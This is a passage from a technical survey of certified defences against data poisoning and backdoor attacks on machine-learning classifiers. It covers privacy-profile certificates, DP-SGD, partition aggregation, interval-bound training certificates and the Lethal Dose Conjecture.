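The factor e^ε limits how much more likely the attack can make any set of outputs, and δ allows for exceptions to that limit. The guarantee also holds for anything computed from the output, so a private training method gives private predictions. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also relies on this property.

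An algorithm satisfies the inequality for many pairs of ε and δ. Its privacy profile, δ(ε), is the smallest valid δ for each ε. The rows below are for Gaussian noise added to a test input, where an attacker moves the input by one standard deviation of the noise and a wrong label starts with 5% of the vote. Each row gives a valid upper limit on the wrong label's share after the attack.

| ε | δ(ε) | Limit on the wrong label's share, e^ε × 5% + δ(ε) |
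|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 43.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.238 | 32.1% |
| 1.14 | 0.103 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 39.0% |

The lowest possible limit, 26.0%, equals the one the Neyman-Pearson argument gives for Gaussian noise. The full profile therefore gives an equally strong guarantee, while a badly chosen pair gives a much weaker one.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* turns this into a general condition. With p1 and p2 as the vote shares of the top two labels, a prediction is safe if

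max over ε of e^(−ε)(p1 − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p2 − δ(ε)) > 1.

The term with p1 is the smallest share the leader could have after the attack. The term with p2 is the smallest combined share of all labels except the runner-up, so one minus this term is the largest share the runner-up could reach. Each maximum is over both negative and positive ε.

### Adding up the privacy loss

The paper combines several random steps by tracking the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability on the original data and its probability on the altered data. Probabilities of independent steps multiply, so their losses add. A computer can find the distribution of the total loss by convolution, which adds every pair of possible losses and multiplies their probabilities. The combined profile at ε is the average of max(1 − e^(ε − loss), 0) over that distribution.

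The software first rounds the losses to a grid in a way that can only weaken the certificate. When a step's output distributions are too complicated, the software replaces them with a simpler pair that is at least as easy to tell apart.

Many earlier certificates kept only one (ε, δ) pair for each step. The simplest rule for combining steps adds their ε values and adds their δ values. Suppose a defence has two Gaussian steps, the attack shifts each by one standard deviation, and the wrong label again starts at 5%. The exact combination is equivalent to one step with a shift of √2 standard deviations, which limits the wrong label to 40.9% of the vote. The addition rule limits it only to 57.9%, even with the best choice of pairs, so it can't certify the prediction.

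### Partition aggregation with noise on the test input

The paper's simplest joint defence picks one of T partition models at random, adds Gaussian noise to the test input and takes the model's label. The vote shares are averages over both random choices. If the attacker changes r of the T parts, the chosen part is unchanged with probability 1 − r/T, and its privacy loss is then zero. Otherwise the loss is infinite, because the original part could not have come from the altered dataset. Adding the loss from the test noise gives the profile

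δ(ε) = r/T + (1 − r/T) × δ_test(ε).

Let w be the share of votes for labels other than the leader, and a the l2 length of the trigger divided by the noise level σ. After the attack, the leader keeps at least

(1 − r/T) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − w/(1 − r/T)) − a)

of the vote. With T = 100 and an exact vote share of 95%, the leader keeps its majority up to these limits:

| Trigger length | Changed parts |
|---|---|
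| 0 | 44 |
| 0.5σ | 38 |
| σ | 27 |
| 1.5σ | 7 |

This calculation does not involve the number of features. An l-infinity limit on the trigger would still reintroduce the factor of √d, but only for the d features of the test input.

The theorem counts a substituted example as one change, but the defender should count it as two, as Levine and Feizi do.

Averaging the votes discards information about individual models. If each of the 100 models gives the leader 95% of the votes on its own noisy copies, each keeps its majority for triggers of length up to 1.64σ. PECAN's counting rule would then cover 49 or 50 changed parts together with a trigger of length σ, while averaging covers 27. But averaging can also help. If half the models give the leader 99% and the other half 45%, PECAN's count is tied, while the average of 72% certifies triggers of length up to 0.58σ when the training data are clean.

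In at least one setting for each dataset, the researchers split the training data into 100 parts, so each model trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images or 600 MNIST images. They also added noise to the training images to help the models handle noisy test inputs, although the proof doesn't require it.

### Noise on the gradients

The paper's other training method, DP-SGD, uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that shows how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error on an example. DP-SGD repeats four steps.

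1. Each training example joins the current batch with probability b.
2. The defender computes a gradient for each example in the batch and shortens any gradient whose l2 length exceeds a limit C.
3. The defender adds up the gradients and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. The result determines the next change to the parameters.

A poisoned example can move the sum by at most C, no matter how many of its features the attacker changes, so the certificate depends on neither s nor d. In the worst case, all the poisoned examples in a batch push the sum in the same direction, and the analysis can ignore every other direction. The number of poisoned examples in a batch follows a binomial distribution.

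The mixture of insertions and removals also matters. An attacker with 100 changes could make 100 insertions, 100 removals or any mixture in between. The paper certifies all 101 mixtures separately, because a single profile combining their worst values of δ(ε) would describe an attack stronger than any real one. The result is tight within a black-box analysis.

With C = 1, σ = 3, batches of about 128 images and eight passes through the data (epochs), each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/b. After k steps, the certificate then covers approximately

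r < σΦ⁻¹(p1) / (b√k)

insertions or removals, taking p2 as 1 − p1. For a vote share of 99%, this is about 48 on CIFAR-10 and 53 on MNIST, and for 95% it is 34 and 37. Partition aggregation with 100 parts has a ceiling of 50.

For a fixed batch size and number of epochs, the DP-SGD radius grows as √n. The largest radius partition aggregation can certify grows in proportion to n if the parts stay the same size. Training longer weakens the DP-SGD certificate. Going from 8 to 15 epochs cuts its radius by about a quarter for the same votes.

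If the defender also adds Gaussian noise to the test input, the two limits combine approximately as

(b√k × r/σ)² + a² < Φ⁻¹(p1)²,

where a is again the trigger length divided by the test noise level. On CIFAR-10 with a 99% vote, the certificate covers a trigger of 2.33 noise levels with clean training data, 2.12 with 20 changed examples and 1.33 with 40.

### The comparison with Liu and colleagues

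*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) had already used this kind of sampling and noise to certify individual predictions against poisoning, and reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. The 2026 paper reports higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than the 2023 analysis gives, and also identifies an error in the 2023 proof. The theorem assumes that r changed examples can move the sum of gradients by at most C, but the true limit is rC.

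The paper's corrected version of their method treats any batch with a poisoned example as if it contained all r of them. This is very pessimistic. With 50 poisoned examples and the CIFAR-10 settings above, about 12% of batches contain a poisoned example, and those batches contain 1.06 on average. The privacy profile instead uses the actual binomial distribution of the number of poisoned examples in a batch. Although a certificate needs a valid proof, the original error may have had little effect on the radii at such settings, since fewer than 1% of batches contain two or more poisoned examples.

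General rules for extending a guarantee from one record to a group lose even more. The rule in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) multiplies one measure of privacy loss by 3^k for a group of k records, which is 59,049 for a group of ten. In *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024), Jiang, Luo and colleagues analysed groups directly and needed less than a tenth of the noise in several settings.

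### Where the size of the model matters

The gradient noise has one coordinate per parameter. The experiments use ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, so the noise in one step has a length of about 3 × √11,000,000, or 10,000. The sum of the shortened gradients of 128 images has a length of at most 128. A larger network gets the same certificate for the same votes, but its training involves more total noise. Some of this noise averages out over the roughly 3,000 steps.

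Input size matters only if it changes the number of parameters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a larger image doesn't necessarily add parameters. In a fully connected network, every new feature adds a weight for each neuron in the first layer.

To limit the loss of accuracy, the researchers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The certificate doesn't cover the pretraining data, so that data has to be clean. They also averaged each example's gradient over 50 altered copies of the image. They kept the network's normalisation constants from pretraining, since recomputing them from each batch would let one example affect the gradients of others. The defender has to train many models to estimate the vote shares. Even if 1,000 models all agree, the certificate on CIFAR-10 covers only about 51 changes at 99.9% confidence.

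### Small changes to many training examples

For attackers who change each training example only slightly, the paper adds Gaussian noise to the training images as well as the gradients, which multiplies each DP-SGD step's δ(ε) by

2Φ(L/(2σ_in)) − 1,

where σ_in is the noise level on the images and L is the l2 length of the attacker's changes. The MNIST experiment used σ_in = 0.2 and allowed a test change of length 0.2. The paper's wording could mean that L is the length for each image, but the proof compares all the altered images at once and therefore needs their combined length, as in RAB. For one image changed by 0.1, the factor is 0.20. For 100 images changed by 0.1 each, the combined length is 1 and the factor is 0.99, so the noise on the images adds almost nothing to the guarantee.

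## Bounding the effect of feature changes through training

DP-SGD limits a poisoned example's influence by clipping its gradient and adding noise. A defender can instead omit the noise and calculate how far an attacker could shift each model parameter. If every parameter setting the attacker could reach gives the same prediction, no allowed attack can change that prediction. This certificate holds with certainty for a single ordinary model, whereas vote-based certificates need many models and treat the learner as a black box.

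Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) call their version of this idea Abstract Gradient Training in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. They fix the starting parameters, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate, so that only the data can change the result. The certificate applies to that starting point and order.

### Following every reachable parameter

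The defender keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and the two limits start out equal. Each batch of training examples then goes through four steps.

1. For every example, the defender bounds the gradient over all parameter values within the current limits. A second calculation also allows for the attacker's changes to the example.
2. For each parameter, the defender takes the gap between the two upper bounds on every example and adds up the r largest gaps. These belong to the examples that an attacker would most like to alter.
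3. The defender adds this sum to the upper bounds for the unaltered examples and divides by the batch size. The result is the largest possible average gradient. The lower bounds give the smallest one in the same way.
4. Training subtracts the learning rate times the average gradient. The new lower limit therefore uses the largest gradient, and the new upper limit uses the smallest.

After the last batch, the defender bounds each label's score for the test input over all the remaining parameter values. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score of one label is above the highest possible score of every other label. The defender also lets the test input vary to cover a backdoor attack.

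The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range. This takes about four times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. In most of Sosnin and colleagues' experiments, the running time rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, but for one set of medical images it rose nearly tenfold.

If the attacker can replace whole examples, the new examples' gradients can be arbitrarily large. The defender then has to clip every coordinate of every gradient to [−κ, κ] during training, so r new examples add at most rκ to each parameter's gradient sum. This bound doesn't depend on s or d.

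The algorithm allows r poisoned examples in every batch because it treats each batch separately. An attacker who knows the order could put all the poisoned examples in one batch, so the certificate covers only r poisoned examples in the whole dataset. With 2 million examples in batches of 10,000 and r = 100, the bounds allow for about 20,000 poisoned examples, but the defender can claim protection against only 100. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin et al.) notes that if the attacker doesn't know the order, the defender could claim a larger guarantee that holds with high probability.

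### One linear unit

As in PECAN's check of a trained model, an attacker who can move every feature by up to e can shift the output of a linear unit, which is a weighted sum of the features, by at most

e × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) ≤ e√d × ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the l2 length of the weights. If only s features can move, only the s largest absolute weights count, and the limit is at most e√s × ‖w‖. For example, 784 equal weights with an l2 length of 1 are each 1/28. With e = 0.1, changing all the features moves the output by 2.8, and changing eight of them moves it by 0.029.

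During training, this shift also changes the gradient. For the squared error (w·x − y)², the gradient for weight j is 2(w·x − y)xⱼ. The attacker's change affects both w·x − y and xⱼ, and w·x − y can change by as much as e√d × ‖w‖. If r of the B examples in a batch are altered, averaging multiplies the largest effect of a single altered example by r/B.

From the second step on, the weights are uncertain, so the output is uncertain for every example in the batch, including those the attacker can't alter. If each weight can be off by h, the output can be off by h × (|x₁| + … + |x_d|), which is up to hd for features between 0 and 1. This error also arises when the attacker replaces whole examples, so clipping the gradients doesn't remove the dependence on d.

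Intervals also represent some attack models poorly. When the change to an example is limited to e in l2 norm, Sosnin and colleagues' method lets every feature move by up to e. The total change can then have an l2 norm of e√d, which is 28 times the real limit on MNIST. Separate intervals for each feature also can't express a limit of s on the number of features that change.

### Why the intervals keep widening

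Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, used the same kind of bounds against an attacker who can slightly change every feature of every training example and of the test input. They showed that the bounds deteriorate because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. If a parameter is uncertain by 0.1 and its update by 0.05, the result is uncertain by 0.15, even if the two errors would cancel in reality. The intervals can therefore never shrink. Once they contain the best parameter values, the direction of the next update is no longer certain, and the intervals may widen indefinitely.

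A constructed case shows how fast interval bounds can loosen. Take a linear unit trained with squared error on examples whose d features all equal 1. Suppose an early attack has left each weight uncertain by h, and all later examples are clean. With a learning rate of 1/(4d), each step halves the prediction error, so it also halves the attacker's effect on the output. In interval arithmetic, however, the output is uncertain by dh, the gradient by 2dh and the update by h/2, so each weight's interval grows to 1.5h. After ten steps, the true range of outputs has shrunk to a thousandth of its original size, while the computed range is 58 times the original.

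Lorenz and colleagues recommend few training steps and small learning rates, but their tests support only the first recommendation. On Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset with two features, certified accuracy was 71% at a learning rate of 0.01 and 75% at 1.0, probably because the higher rate needed fewer steps. Larger networks raised certified accuracy at first, but going from 30 to 40 units per layer cut it from 79% to 63%.

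### What interval bounds have certified

Without pretraining, FullCert certified 75% of test points on Two-Moons against changes of 0.001 per feature. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, it certified 60% against changes of 0.0001, which is about a fortieth of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Guessing between the two digits would be right about half the time.

Sosnin and colleagues tested larger datasets, with a limit on the number of poisoned examples per batch.

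| Data | Features | Attacker changes | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 11 | Features, labels | 10,000 | 1 |
| MNIST | 784, reduced to 32 | Labels | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans (OCT-MNIST) | 784 | Features, labels | 6,000 | 2 |
| Driving video | 39,600 | Labels | 10,000 | 2 |

Training uses large batches and few passes over the data because the bounds are otherwise useless. A large batch dilutes the effect of r poisoned examples. This dilution made no difference in FullCert's tests, where the attacker could alter every example.

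The retinal scans are the most informative test of feature changes. Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network to recognise diseased eyes, leaving out the rarest disease and using a method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the image. They then retrained only its fully connected layers, with 3,000 possibly poisoned scans of the missing disease in each batch of 6,000. The certificate still guaranteed at least the original network's accuracy when the attacker could change about 500 scans per batch by 0.02 per pixel, or five grey levels. When the attacker could change only labels, the same guarantee held for about 600 scans per batch.

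The driving test has by far the most features, but it provides little evidence about feature changes because the attacker could alter only the steering angles, and the layers that process the image stayed fixed.

None of these experiments varies the number of features while keeping the task the same. In the household electricity tests, the guarantees became weaker as the network got wider or deeper. More features would also mean more parameters to bound, since each additional input to a fully connected network adds a weight for every unit in the first layer.

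### Solving each training step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) replaces interval arithmetic within each training step with an exact calculation. In one of the paper's examples, a small network takes two inputs, each between 0 and 2. It computes their sum and the first input minus the second, replaces the difference with zero if it is negative, and then subtracts the sum. Interval arithmetic gives an output between −4 and 2. An output of 2 would require a sum of 0 and a difference of 2, which is impossible, and the true maximum is 0.

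For each parameter, the defender solves two optimisation problems to find its smallest and largest values after the training step. The constraints describe the allowed data, the network, its gradients and the update. They contain products of two unknowns, such as a weight and a feature, and binary variables that record whether each unit is active. The defender then keeps only the resulting interval for each parameter and repeats the process for the next step.

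The table gives certified accuracy for small networks when every feature of every training example can move by 0.01. The clean accuracies are for training without an attack.

| Data | Features | Clean accuracy | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 2 | not reported | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris flowers, three species | 4 | 84% | 68% | 72% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 95% | 38% | 51% |

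On Two-Moons, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other for changes of 0.0001 and 0.001, so the looseness of intervals matters mainly for larger attacks. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the low figures for breast cancer to the larger number of features, which gives the attacker more control. The formula for a linear unit is consistent with this, since √30 is 2.7 times √4. But the datasets also differ in difficulty and size, and part of the drop may come from the bounds.

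With exact steps, the intervals can shrink, and Lorenz and colleagues saw no divergence in their experiments. They argue that training remains stable because every reachable parameter setting keeps getting closer to the optimum. The intervals around those settings can still widen because they don't capture how the parameters depend on each other. In the constructed case above, an exact step multiplies each interval by 1.5 − 1/d. The table shows the range of outputs after ten steps, compared with a starting value of 1.

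| Features | True range | Exact steps | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1 | 58 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 9.3 | 58 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 46 | 58 |
| 784 | 0.001 | 57 | 58 |

Exact steps give the right answer with one feature but are hardly better than interval arithmetic with 784. This case is extreme because all the features move together. If the features are centred on zero and uncorrelated, exact steps over the full dataset shrink the intervals for any number of features d. Real images fall between these two cases.

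MIBP-Cert can also use detailed knowledge of what could be wrong with the data. Lorenz and colleagues applied it to a health survey of 714 older adults with 14 multiple-choice answers each. When any missing answer about mental health could take any valid value, 98.6% of predictions were guaranteed not to change, compared with 95.8% when missing values in all 14 answers could vary. Restricting changes to certain features, such as the editable ones in Severi and colleagues' malware attack, lets MIBP-Cert guarantee more predictions without noise designed for that restriction.

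This method takes much more computing time than interval methods. On Two-Moons, one pass through the data took 19 seconds at the smallest attack size, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 seconds for interval methods. The test network had only 102 parameters. A network of the same shape with 784 inputs would have 15,742 parameters, so each training step would require solving 31,484 optimisation problems, each much larger.

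### Solving the whole training run

In their 2026 paper on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues encode all the training steps in a single optimization problem, so they don't need to replace the reachable parameters with intervals. A binary variable for each training example records whether the attacker has changed it, and at most r examples can be changed. Other variables represent the altered features and labels, the output and gradient of each example at every step, and the parameters after every step. The trained model is then applied to the test set, and the solver searches for the attack that causes the most errors.

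The method is sound, so it never certifies a false guarantee. It is also complete, because given enough time it finds the exact worst case and therefore certifies every true guarantee. Both properties hold for one starting point and one order of the data.

Every valid solution the solver finds is a working attack, so the damage it causes is a lower bound on the worst-case damage. The solver also calculates an upper bound, which is a certificate even if the solver runs out of time. If the two bounds are equal, they give the exact worst-case damage.

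All the models tested had a single linear layer. The largest dataset had 320 diabetes patients with ten features each, and the attacker could change 50 of the labels by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training error oscillate instead of settling. On Iris, with 80 flowers and four features, the attacker could replace eight examples. On the synthetic data, the attacker could flip at most five labels, but even five labels can be chosen from 100 in 75 million ways.

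*Abstract Gradient Training* shows how the size of such a program grows. For L layers of W units, with k steps on batches of B examples, it needs on the order of

- WLBk + n yes-or-no variables,
- W²Lk + WLBk + nd continuous variables, and
- W²Lk + WLBk constraints that contain products of variables.

The nd term counts the feature values in the training set, which number 320 for Iris and 47 million for MNIST. The formula assumes that the input is no wider than the other layers. If it is wider, the first layer has about dW weights, and the program needs a new copy of them at every training step. Each constraint for a first-layer unit then contains d products. The size of the program therefore grows linearly with d, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially, mainly with the number of binary variables.

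Some versions of the method are faster but less accurate. Sosnin and colleagues describe one that replaces each product with linear bounds and lets yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The modelled attacker can then "half-poison" twice as many examples. No real attacker can do this, but the certificate remains valid. Another version solves a sliding window of recent training steps and summarises earlier ones with bounds.

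### Loose bounds and real weakness

A low certified accuracy from these methods can mean that the model is vulnerable or that the bounds are loose. The bounds are loose partly because the interval algorithm picks the worst r examples separately for each parameter. Suppose altering one example would mainly raise the first weight, and altering another would mainly raise the second. With r = 1, the bounds allow both weights to rise by the full amount, but a real attacker could alter only one of the two examples.

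Sosnin and colleagues compared their bounds with actual attacks on the electricity data. They altered 2,000 examples per batch by up to 0.02 per feature and steered the attack towards particular parameters. The parameters stayed close to their normal path, while the certified intervals were much wider. This doesn't prove the model was safe, because the attacks were simple and a better one might move the parameters further.

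The exact method shows that incomplete methods give loose bounds on tiny models, where they certified no accuracy even when the exact worst case left some intact. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this failure to the small datasets, in which each poisoned example has more weight. The bounds are probably loose for larger networks too, but nobody can yet solve the problem exactly at that scale to measure by how much.

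### Compared with counting votes

Knowledge of the learner helps most when an attacker makes small changes to many examples. FullCert's 75% on Two-Moons holds even if the attacker alters every training example. Partition aggregation and bagging, which count poisoned examples, can't certify anything against such an attack. For the retinal scans, a change of 0.02 per pixel across 500 images has a combined l2 norm of 12.5, about ten times RAB's largest budget on MNIST. This comparison favors the interval method, since the attacker could influence only the last layers of a network already trained to be robust to small changes.

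Loose bounds can also cancel the advantage. FullCert's attack on the MNIST digits has a combined length of only 0.28 over all 9,831 training images. RAB's budget of 1.23 would cover changes more than four times as large, but RAB needs all 1,000 models to agree and gives a weaker guarantee when the test image changes too.

Sosnin and colleagues report that partition aggregation with 3,000 models beats their method at every attack size when the attacker flips labels on MNIST. Their method beats label smoothing only for small numbers of flips. But it needs only one model and can analyse a training procedure already in use.

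Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A model in a partition ensemble normally loses its certified vote as soon as one poisoned example reaches its part of the data. If each model had its own certificate, it could keep its vote until several poisoned examples had reached its part. But partition aggregation gives each model a small dataset, while interval bounds need large batches to dilute the poison.

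## How the difficulty of the task limits every defence

The certificate formula for partition aggregation doesn't include the number of features, d, but the guarantee can still depend on d in practice because extra features can make the base models better or worse. The guarantee then depends mainly on how many clean examples the task requires. This requirement limits every defence, whereas the smoothing ceilings apply to only one family of methods.

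### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang and colleagues state their conjecture for one test input at a time. Let n0 be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives that input its most likely label with a fixed probability, such as 90%. Suppose the defender has n training examples, some of them poisoned. According to the conjecture, an attacker who changes on the order of n/n0 examples on average can make any learner do no better than random guessing on that input. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples.

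If n/n0 of the n training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n0 contains one poisoned example on average, so the defender can't count on finding enough clean data. The limit varies between inputs. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to recognise than an 8, so predictions for the 1 should tolerate more poisoning of the same training set.

The conjecture covers only learners that depend on the training data. A program that labels every image "cat" needs no examples and classifies cats correctly however the training set is poisoned. Wang and colleagues exclude such programs in one proof by requiring that swapping two labels throughout the training set also swaps them in the predictions. They define the permitted learners separately for each task and give no general rule. Prior knowledge, such as a network pretrained on clean data, can reduce n0 and so raise the limit.

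### Making one task look like another

The general argument compares two possible distributions of training examples, U and V, for which the test input has different correct labels. Let δ be their total variation distance, the measure applied earlier to BagFlip's noise. By the coupling lemma, examples can be drawn from U and V in pairs whose members differ with probability only δ.

This has two consequences:

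- With n0 clean examples, the chance that any pair differs is at most n0 × δ. A learner's behaviour under U and V can't differ by more than that, so it needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart.
- An attacker can replace each example from U with its partner from V. This changes δn examples on average, and the result is indistinguishable from a clean dataset drawn from V.

If δ is 0.01, the defender needs at least dozens of clean examples, and the attacker needs to change 1% of the training set. The attack works against every learner, however much computation the defender uses.

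The argument supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. It shows that n0 is at least about 1/δ, but the conjectured limit of n/n0 would also require n0 to be at most a constant times 1/δ.

### Where the limit holds

Wang and colleagues analyse two simple tasks in which n0 does have the right size. In the first, inputs and labels match one to one. This is like having a perfect feature extractor that has already grouped the images, so the learner only has to find out each group's label. With k labels, it needs on the order of k examples. An attacker who swaps two labels changes 2/k of the training set and makes those two labels indistinguishable.

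In the second task, the label of one input gives no information about the label of any other, so the learner can only memorise. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, a test input appears at least once among 2,300 clean examples with probability 90%. A training set of 50,000 contains about 50 copies of it, and removing them all leaves the learner with no information about its label. The conjecture's formula gives 50,000/2,300, or about 22, which is the same order of magnitude as 50.

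### Two Gaussian classes

Wang and colleagues also study classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds, with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature. They give no numerical example, but their formulas show how d can matter. If two equally common classes have centres 4 apart, a defender who knew the centres would classify 97.7% of test inputs correctly, whatever d is.

A typical test input lies about √d from its own centre and √(d + 16) from the other, so it is only about 8/√d closer to the right centre. An attacker can make the wrong centre the closer one by moving the other class's cloud towards the input by slightly more than this gap.

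The total variation distance between the old and new clouds is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable has an absolute value of at most half the gap. (Wang and colleagues include the half in their lemma but omit it in the next line, which roughly doubles the result for small gaps.) The attacker only has to change one class, so the altered share of the whole training set is half the total variation distance.

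| Features | Distance between centres | Gap | Total variation distance | Share of training set altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 5.7% |
| 3,072 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.9% |
| 150,528 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| 3,072 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 5.7% |
| 3,072 | 7.9 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 11% |

In the first three rows, the added features contain only noise, and the share the attacker must alter falls roughly as 1/√d. In the fourth row, the new features also move the centres just far enough apart to cancel that fall. In the last row, each new feature separates the classes as much as each old one did, and the attack is harder than with 784 features.

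The attack would be hard to notice. With 784 features, it reduces the distance between the centres only from 4 to 3.97, and accuracy on other test inputs stays at about 97.7%. It works because the shift points towards one particular input, and in high dimensions other inputs vary little in that direction.

This example doesn't establish the n/n0 limit, though. To label the typical input correctly with 95% probability, a classifier that estimates both centres by averaging needs about 134 clean examples when d is 784 and about 520 when d is 3,072. The number needed therefore grows in proportion to d, and n/n0 would fall from 0.75% of the training set to 0.19%. The attack in the table needs much more poisoned data than that. Wang and colleagues prove only that n0 is at least on the order of 2/δ for two classes, but telling two close Gaussians apart takes on the order of 1/δ² examples.

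### Noisy labels break the formula

A simpler case shows that the n/n0 limit can be wrong. Suppose all training examples have the same features, and 51% have one label and 49% the other. The defender predicts the more common label. To be right with 95% probability, the defender needs about 6,800 clean examples, so with 50,000 training examples, n/n0 is about 7. But the leading label is ahead by about 1,000 examples, so the attacker has to relabel about 500 to produce a tie.

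If the split is 55% to 45%, n/n0 is about 185 and the attacker has to relabel about 2,500 examples. The ratio between the two numbers grows as the split approaches 50–50, so no constant factor can correct the formula for all such tasks. The conjecture's formal statement allows noisy labels, so it needs an additional condition, such as requiring that the features nearly determine the labels. The attack that replaces a fraction δ of the examples is valid with or without noise.

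The 51–49 case also matters for the claim that partition aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor. With about n0 examples in each part, the defender has n/n0 models. If the leading label is ahead by a fixed share of the votes, say one half, the radius is a quarter of n/n0, which is the same order as the conjectured limit. But in the 51–49 case, parts of one example each would give a far larger radius than parts of 6,800. Each model would be barely better than a coin toss, but the 50,000 models together would have a lead of 1,000 votes.

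### More efficient learners and larger certificates

If the conjecture holds, a defender can improve partition aggregation by finding a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made rules for randomly altering training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. They kept the network design from Levine and Feizi's original experiments.

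The new base models reached about the same accuracy as the old ones with half as many images on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as many on the GTSRB traffic signs. Wang and colleagues then divided the data into more parts, so that each base model was about as accurate as before. At similar certified accuracy, the ensemble could tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

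The number of features did not change, so these gains came entirely from better use of the data. Augmentation may not explain all of them, because the new models also trained for three to five times as many passes, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. One set of augmentation rules had been designed for CIFAR-10, which could let information about the full dataset reach every model. But rules designed for ImageNet gave a similar improvement on CIFAR-10.

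Wang and colleagues also tested the converse, that a stronger defence should use a more efficient learner. A nearest-neighbour defence by Jia and colleagues had tolerated far more poisoning on CIFAR-10 than partition aggregation when low ordinary accuracy was acceptable. It compared images by a feature its designers had chosen in advance, the directions of edges. Partition aggregation became about as robust as that defence when Wang and colleagues used a similar nearest-neighbour rule for its base models.

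Both experiments support the practical advice to look for efficient learners. They don't test whether some entirely different defence could exceed the limit.

### Which tasks resist poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that a defender usually can't calculate n0. They also argue that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attackers who only insert examples and want to raise the overall error rate. The conjecture's attacker can also remove examples and needs to change only one prediction.

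One study tested several known poisoning attacks on linear classifiers that had no defence, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set. The best attack raised the error rate by less than 4 percentage points when the task was to distinguish the digit 1 from 7, or 6 from 9. It added about 9 points on photographs of dogs and fish, and more than 30 on the Enron emails, a spam-filtering dataset. Removing the Enron emails closest to the decision boundary made the task easier when no data was poisoned, but the classifier remained highly vulnerable to poisoning.

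Suya and colleagues explain much of the difference by projecting the data onto the direction that the classifier uses. A task is more robust if, along this direction, the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can't place examples far out. The number of features can affect all three. If each of the d features lies between 0 and 1, the projections of the permitted examples onto a unit vector can span up to √d. Extra features may therefore give the attacker more room, but they can also move the classes apart, as in the Gaussian example. These results concern average error under known attacks, with proofs for idealised distributions, so they are not certificates for individual inputs.

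### Error rates from learning theory

Learning theory replaces n0 with the VC dimension, V, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. V is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible combination. A straight line in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen, so V is 3. For linear classifiers with d features, V is d + 1.

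Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who sees the test input and replaces a fraction η of the training examples. If some classifier in the family is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is on the order of V × η. Their defence is a version of partition aggregation:

1. The defender makes about seven parts for every poisoned example to be tolerated, so each part has about 1/(7η) examples.
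2. The defender trains a model on each part, with a learner whose average error is at most V divided by the number of examples. That is at most 7Vη.
3. By Markov's inequality, at least a sixth of the models are wrong on a random test input with probability at most 6 × 7Vη = 42Vη.
4. For all other inputs, fewer than a sixth of the models are wrong, and the attacker can corrupt at most another sixth. The majority is still right.

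To prove the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues construct a distribution with one very common input and V − 1 rare ones whose labels are unrelated to each other. Each rare input makes up about η/2 of the data, so the attacker can often relabel every copy of it. This forces an error of at least Vη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. The construction is close to the memorisation task that Wang and colleagues use.

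Both bounds on error grow at the same rate with V, but they differ greatly in size. With 784 features, 60,000 examples and one poisoned example, the upper bound is 55%, worse than guessing, while the lower bound is 0.04%. With 10 features and 10 poisoned examples, the upper bound is 7.7%. The V × η rate also describes the worst distribution for the whole family. Adding a useless feature raises V by one, but this doesn't hurt a learner that ignores the feature.

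The defence in these proofs predicts by a vote, which usually isn't a linear classifier. If the defender must output a single linear classifier, Hanneke and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as d³η. They leave open whether a better rate is possible.

### When no classifier is perfect

Hanneke and colleagues show that when even the best classifier in the family makes errors, an attacker with a small budget can push a deterministic learner's error to about twice that of the best classifier. If the best classifier is wrong almost half the time, the attacker can make the learner wrong almost always.

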